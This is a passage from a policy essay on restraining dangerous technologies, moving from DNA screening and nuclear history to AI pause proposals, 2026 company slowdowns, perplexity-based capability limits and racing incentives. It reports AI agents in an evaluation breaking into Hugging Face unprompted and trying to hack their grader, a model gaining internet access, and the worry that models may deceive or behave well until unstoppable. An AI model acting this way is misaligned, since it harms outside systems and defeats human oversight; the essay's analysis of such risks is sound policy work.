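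One of its most concrete proposals was to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen every order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The US government had recommended screening in 2010, and many large suppliers already did it voluntarily. In 2024 the White House required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that requirement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union.

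Screening costs little and hardly anyone opposes it in principle, so this slow progress is a bad sign. The difficulty is again coordination. A company that screens carefully pays for it and may lose impatient customers to one that doesn't. If 19 of 20 suppliers screen their orders, someone with bad intentions can go to the twentieth.

Other proposals did better. The brief recommended government oversight of publicly funded research in the most dangerous areas. A month later, the United States paused funding for some experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous, and it replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. Officials cited recent accidents at government laboratories as a reason for the pause, so the brief probably had little to do with it. The brief also recommended making governments accountable to future generations, and Wales passed a law to that effect in 2015.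 It called for vaccines that researchers could quickly adapt to new diseases, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded in 2017 after the West African Ebola epidemic, does similar work. Its suggestion that dangerous laboratories carry insurance against catastrophic accidents seems to have had no effect. On the whole, governments acted where an accident or an epidemic had just frightened them, a pattern the brief was meant to prevent.

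### When restraint is easier

| Case | Who could go ahead | Could outsiders see the work? | What restraint would cost | Did experts agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | A few states | Yes, if inspectors could enter | A major military advantage | Mostly, about the danger | No agreement |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Partly, through funders and journals | A few months' delay | Yes, that the risks were unknown | The pause held |
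| Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Nobody yet | Partly, through funders and journals | Little | Mostly | No known projects |
| DNA screening, 2025 | Many suppliers | Poorly | A small cost, mainly to careful companies | Mostly | Largely voluntary |

The nuclear arms race went ahead even though it involved few states and their plants were large and conspicuous. The small number of nuclear states did make later treaties easier to negotiate, and satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. But in 1946 the American and Soviet governments both wanted the bomb more than they wanted an agreement. Biologists who put off experiments in 1974 gave up much less, because they risked losing a publication to a rival but didn't expect the delay to expose their country to invasion.

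Being able to detect violations matters most when the temptation to cheat is strong. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspection system. Barnard and colleagues had warned in 1946 that a ban supported only by promises would put enormous pressure on good faith. Biological work is also much easier to hide than uranium enrichment, so agreements in biology depend more on whether people want to break them.

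Four cases can't show how much each condition contributes, and the mirror bacteria case is hardly a test yet, since nobody has had to give up a project that was about to succeed. The conditions will probably get worse with time. If the components become cheap, more people will be able to try, funders will have less influence, and a small laboratory will be harder to notice. Scientists and governments therefore have the best chance of agreeing on limits now, while nobody can yet take the most dangerous step.

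## The argument applied to artificial intelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to work out what good AI policy would look like well before anyone could build superintelligence. They assume for the sake of argument that it could arrive this century, and ask how that prospect should change the priorities of people with different moral theories and political programmes, without choosing among them.

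Bostrom and colleagues use what they call a "vector field" approach, named after the diagrams that show which way a current flows at each point. Suppose one government gives international coordination a priority of 2 out of 10 and another gives it 7. Bostrom and colleagues argue that both should rate it higher if superintelligence is coming, say at 4 and 9, without judging which government is right (the numbers are invented).

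Many of the proposed priorities concern what humanity could gain or lose from superintelligence. It could bring enormous benefits, and people alive now would like to enjoy some of them. It could also destroy humanity, so a policy is better if it leads to more good safety work. Coordination failures become more likely because developers in a race may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and avoid safeguards that slow their systems down. Superintelligence might also help somebody discover a cheap doomsday device, like the easy bomb.

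These priorities conflict, so together they don't justify delay. Bostrom and colleagues don't insist on a treaty either. They would consider gradual improvements to global institutions, but also a path that gives one actor enough of an advantage to stabilise the world in an emergency. That path is close to the concentration of power that Caplan feared. Their list is still a useful test of any restriction. A pause would do badly on it if companies spent the time racing to buy chips and neglected safety research.

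### Proposals to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They openly based their case on the gap, complaining of a race to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Druzin and colleagues report that "there was no pause".

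Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about technical research, and it resembles Bostrom's reason for preferring a late pause, but it is weaker when applied to institutions, which take years to build. Amodei was still asking for independent evaluators and international talks in 2026, and governments could have started on both in 2023.

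The same charity organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Requiring scientific consensus addresses one part of the gap, ignorance of consequences, while requiring public buy-in is about consent and would apply even if experts understood the technology perfectly.

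The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and how many dissenters would be too many. It also bans systems based on how capable they turn out to be, which researchers can't be sure of before training them. An enforceable ban needs a rule about something inspectors can see.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty under which an international authority would monitor the world's AI chips. They suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside its supervision. They would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods, and they want governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by force.

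The limit on chips would soon become useless without the ban on research, extreme as that ban looks. If better methods tripled each chip's output every year (a hypothetical rate), then after five years eight chips would do the work that 1,944 do today.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and that even a kinder and more peaceful world would perish without this knowledge. They set no date for lifting the ban, though they hope that people with enhanced intelligence might eventually solve the problem. A treaty this severe makes sense if they are right that disaster is nearly certain. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent could accept much of their reasoning and still want a milder treaty.

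### A duty to regulate

All these proposals ask governments to choose restraint, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already requires them to regulate AI. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but Druzin and colleagues say experts generally agree that the chance isn't zero. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. Human rights law also obliges states to protect life, not just to refrain from taking it. They conclude that states must act against the risk before scientists agree on its size.

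This argument doesn't depend on a gap between capability and wisdom, since a very wise civilisation facing the same uncertain danger would have the same duty. The paper brings in the gap only to explain why the duty matters, finding that existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act, deal with narrower harms such as threats to privacy and consumer safety. That criticism became less accurate in July 2025, when the EU published a voluntary code of practice in which it asked developers of the most capable models to assess risks including loss of control over those models.

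The argument's legal basis is weaker than its moral one. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. China has signed the main treaty protecting the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but has never ratified it. A duty to regulate also leaves the choice of regulation open, so one government might try to satisfy it with a reporting requirement and another with a ban. The argument is most useful against a government that proposes to do nothing.

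### The companies slow down

By 2026, some of the people building AI were making the argument from the gap. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems were mature enough to use it. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported pacing it (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*).

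That month a large group of OpenAI's AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to. In August OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, attributes the decision to the attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The company moved resources to safety at the same time, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

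OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause the following month. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without a live connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. OpenAI would like these documents to become *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other dangerous industries, but concedes that AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

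These pauses had a clear cause, and the September one ended with new safeguards in place. They were also very short, and OpenAI alone decided when to start and end them. They are an encouraging sign that a company can stop when it discovers a fault, but they provide much less evidence about whether a company would stay paused for two years because of a danger it couldn't fix.

The Hugging Face attack led Amodei to fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He therefore wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreement with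 authoritarian ones. He thinks even one or two extra years, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He asks for legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

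A two-week wait between models has a greater effect as development speeds up. If each model takes 90 days to produce the next, the wait makes the cycle about 16 per cent longer. If AI cuts this to 20 days, the wait makes it 70 per cent longer. The wait also limits development to 26 cycles a year, however fast the machines become. But two weeks is very little time to understand a new kind of mind, and a company can abandon a voluntary rule when a rival gets ahead.

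In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Passing each limit would require adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

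In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't say what the first limit would be, name anyone to check compliance, or suggest a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That is true for now, because a conditional limit can restrain a company only once someone has written down the condition.

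On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would end the restriction | Who would judge | Does it rest on a gap? |
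|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | Six months or more of work on safety rules | Laboratories and outside auditors | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Partly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Unmonitored chips and research on efficiency | Knowledge of how to build it safely | An international authority | Yes, in technical knowledge |
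| Druzin and colleagues, 2025 | Left to states | Left to states | States, under international law | No |
| Amodei, 2026 | The pace of progress | Better safeguards | Evaluators and governments | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | AI's lead over people | Adequate safeguards, one limit at a time | Nobody named | Yes |
| Burnham, 2026 | AI beyond human control | Nothing | Independent checkers | Partly |

The companies' proposals deal with a narrower gap than the one Bostrom describes, because they cover only whether developers can monitor and contain their systems. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but effective safeguards don't help anyone make that decision.

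### Measuring a limit

Deciding when AI has reached a limit requires a way to measure it. Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that came next, its *loss* on that fragment is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations, so a lower number means a better model.

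The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. The difference between a fairly unreliable chatbot and a model that can do research mathematics is therefore less than a quarter of a point of loss, so negotiators would have to negotiate a stopping point to the second decimal place.

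Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power, the measure regulators have mostly used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the testing organisation METR who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some evidence for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that number to define a frontier model.

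Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. The Rupture Brief gives his example: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. If companies limited only loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to break into the system that graded them, and training a model to earn rewards could encourage such behaviour.

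Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. A limit gives companies a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, whereas an ordinary benchmark gives them a reason to inflate their results, for instance by training on the answers. A company close to the limit could raise its measured loss by adding messy, unpredictable code to its test. Outside evaluators with a common test could prevent that particular manipulation, and Kaplan does want evaluators inside the companies.

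In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would still allow. He compared the scores over time, on a general index of capability, of reasoning models that anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models of this kind, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, if the result also holds for the leading companies' private models, and Ivanov isn't sure that it does. Such a cap would work poorly as a ban, but it would be quite a good way to gain time, because capabilities that would otherwise take two years would take nearly four.

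### Rivals who don't stop

Many people object that restraint by one country or company lets another win. Amodei worries about this with authoritarian states, and the failure of the 1946 nuclear negotiations supports the objection. But countries could control their nuclear bombs. The makers of a superintelligence have less to gain from building it first if it might kill them along with everyone else.

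An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two countries values building superintelligence first at +10, seeing the other succeed at −20, a ruined world at −100, and a world where neither builds it at 0. Let *p* be the chance that building it ruins the world. If the other country keeps an agreement to stop, cheating is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*

Cheating has a positive value only if *p* is below about 9 per cent. At 1 per cent, it is worth 8.9, so each side needs inspectors to stop the other from cheating. At 50 per cent, it is worth −45, and neither side would want to cheat.

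The countries could still end up racing when *p* is 50 per cent. If one country is sure that the other will build anyway, standing aside is worth −60 and joining the race is worth −52.5, assuming equal chances of winning and no extra risk from the race. Both would much prefer to stop together, but each has to believe that the other will stop. They also have to agree about the danger. A government that puts *p* at 2 per cent would break a treaty that its rival, which puts it at 50 per cent, would willingly keep.

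Sharing evidence about accidents could therefore help an agreement nearly as much as inspecting data centres. The United States and China took a small step towards this in September 2026. Amodei welcomes a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, but also wants to keep American restrictions on chip exports.

Competition law is a further obstacle for companies, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

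Several people saying similar things in public isn't necessarily an agreement, and each company is free to slow down alone. A pact between companies would be legally riskier, even if it were well-intentioned. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The simplest remedy is for legislators to set the limit, so that companies are obeying a law instead of making a deal.

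Limits could also help the companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. He doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

The effect on competition depends on the kind of limit. A cap on capability stops the leader from advancing while others catch up, whereas a rule that slows everyone by the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged. Expensive audits favour companies large enough to afford them, unless small developers are exempt.

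Karpf's objection is strongest against voluntary arrangements like the one President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Legislation like that Amodei requested two months later would answer the objection better, though the leading companies would no doubt lobby over its wording.

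### Waiting for evidence

Others think governments should restrict AI only as far as the evidence justifies. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. He then asked for advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about safety, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and that governments collect reports of harmful incidents. It didn't recommend a pause or a ceiling on capability.

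The group counts experiments, simulations and lessons from history as evidence, as well as harm to actual victims. The experts say that people could predict the great harm a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. They also recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies hid known dangers from the public. If AI companies hold the best evidence about AI, a government that waits for it to appear may wait a long time, so the law has to require companies to disclose it.

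Disclosure takes little effort, and a supporter of precaution can accept every one of these recommendations. The disagreement is over what to do in the meantime. Events in 2026 partly supported the Californian approach. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, outsiders investigated it, and it prompted two leading companies to slow down, which three years of theoretical warnings had not done. But people can't count on a small accident happening before a large one, because a more capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped.

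Evidence also has to lead to action. In September 2025 California passed a law, based partly on the report, that requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents within 15 days, but doesn't require them to stop training. A government could add that requirement by specifying in advance which findings would trigger a pause. This would also supply the conditions missing from Altman and Brockman's proposal. A company would find it harder to explain away a bad result if it had already agreed what the result would mean.

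### Waiting for wiser machines

One argument against delay fully accepts the gap. If people lack the wisdom to manage powerful technology, and AI could improve their judgement, then slowing AI down also delays that improvement. Amodei makes a related claim about defence, expecting well-built AI systems to be among the best protection against careless or malicious ones.

The possibility that AI could make people wiser counts heavily against stopping all use of it, but hardly anyone proposes that. A limit on the most capable models would still let people use existing ones to test safeguards, check arguments and forecast the effects of policies. During the delay, people would lose only the extra wisdom the next model could have provided. That loss might be considerable if the next model gave much better advice and people could tell that it did. But a good forecasting record wouldn't show that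 they should trust its advice on building a superintelligence.

A developer who can't tell whether a model is trying to mislead its users has a reason to delay the model's successor. The same uncertainty is a reason not to rely on the model's advice about whether the delay is necessary.
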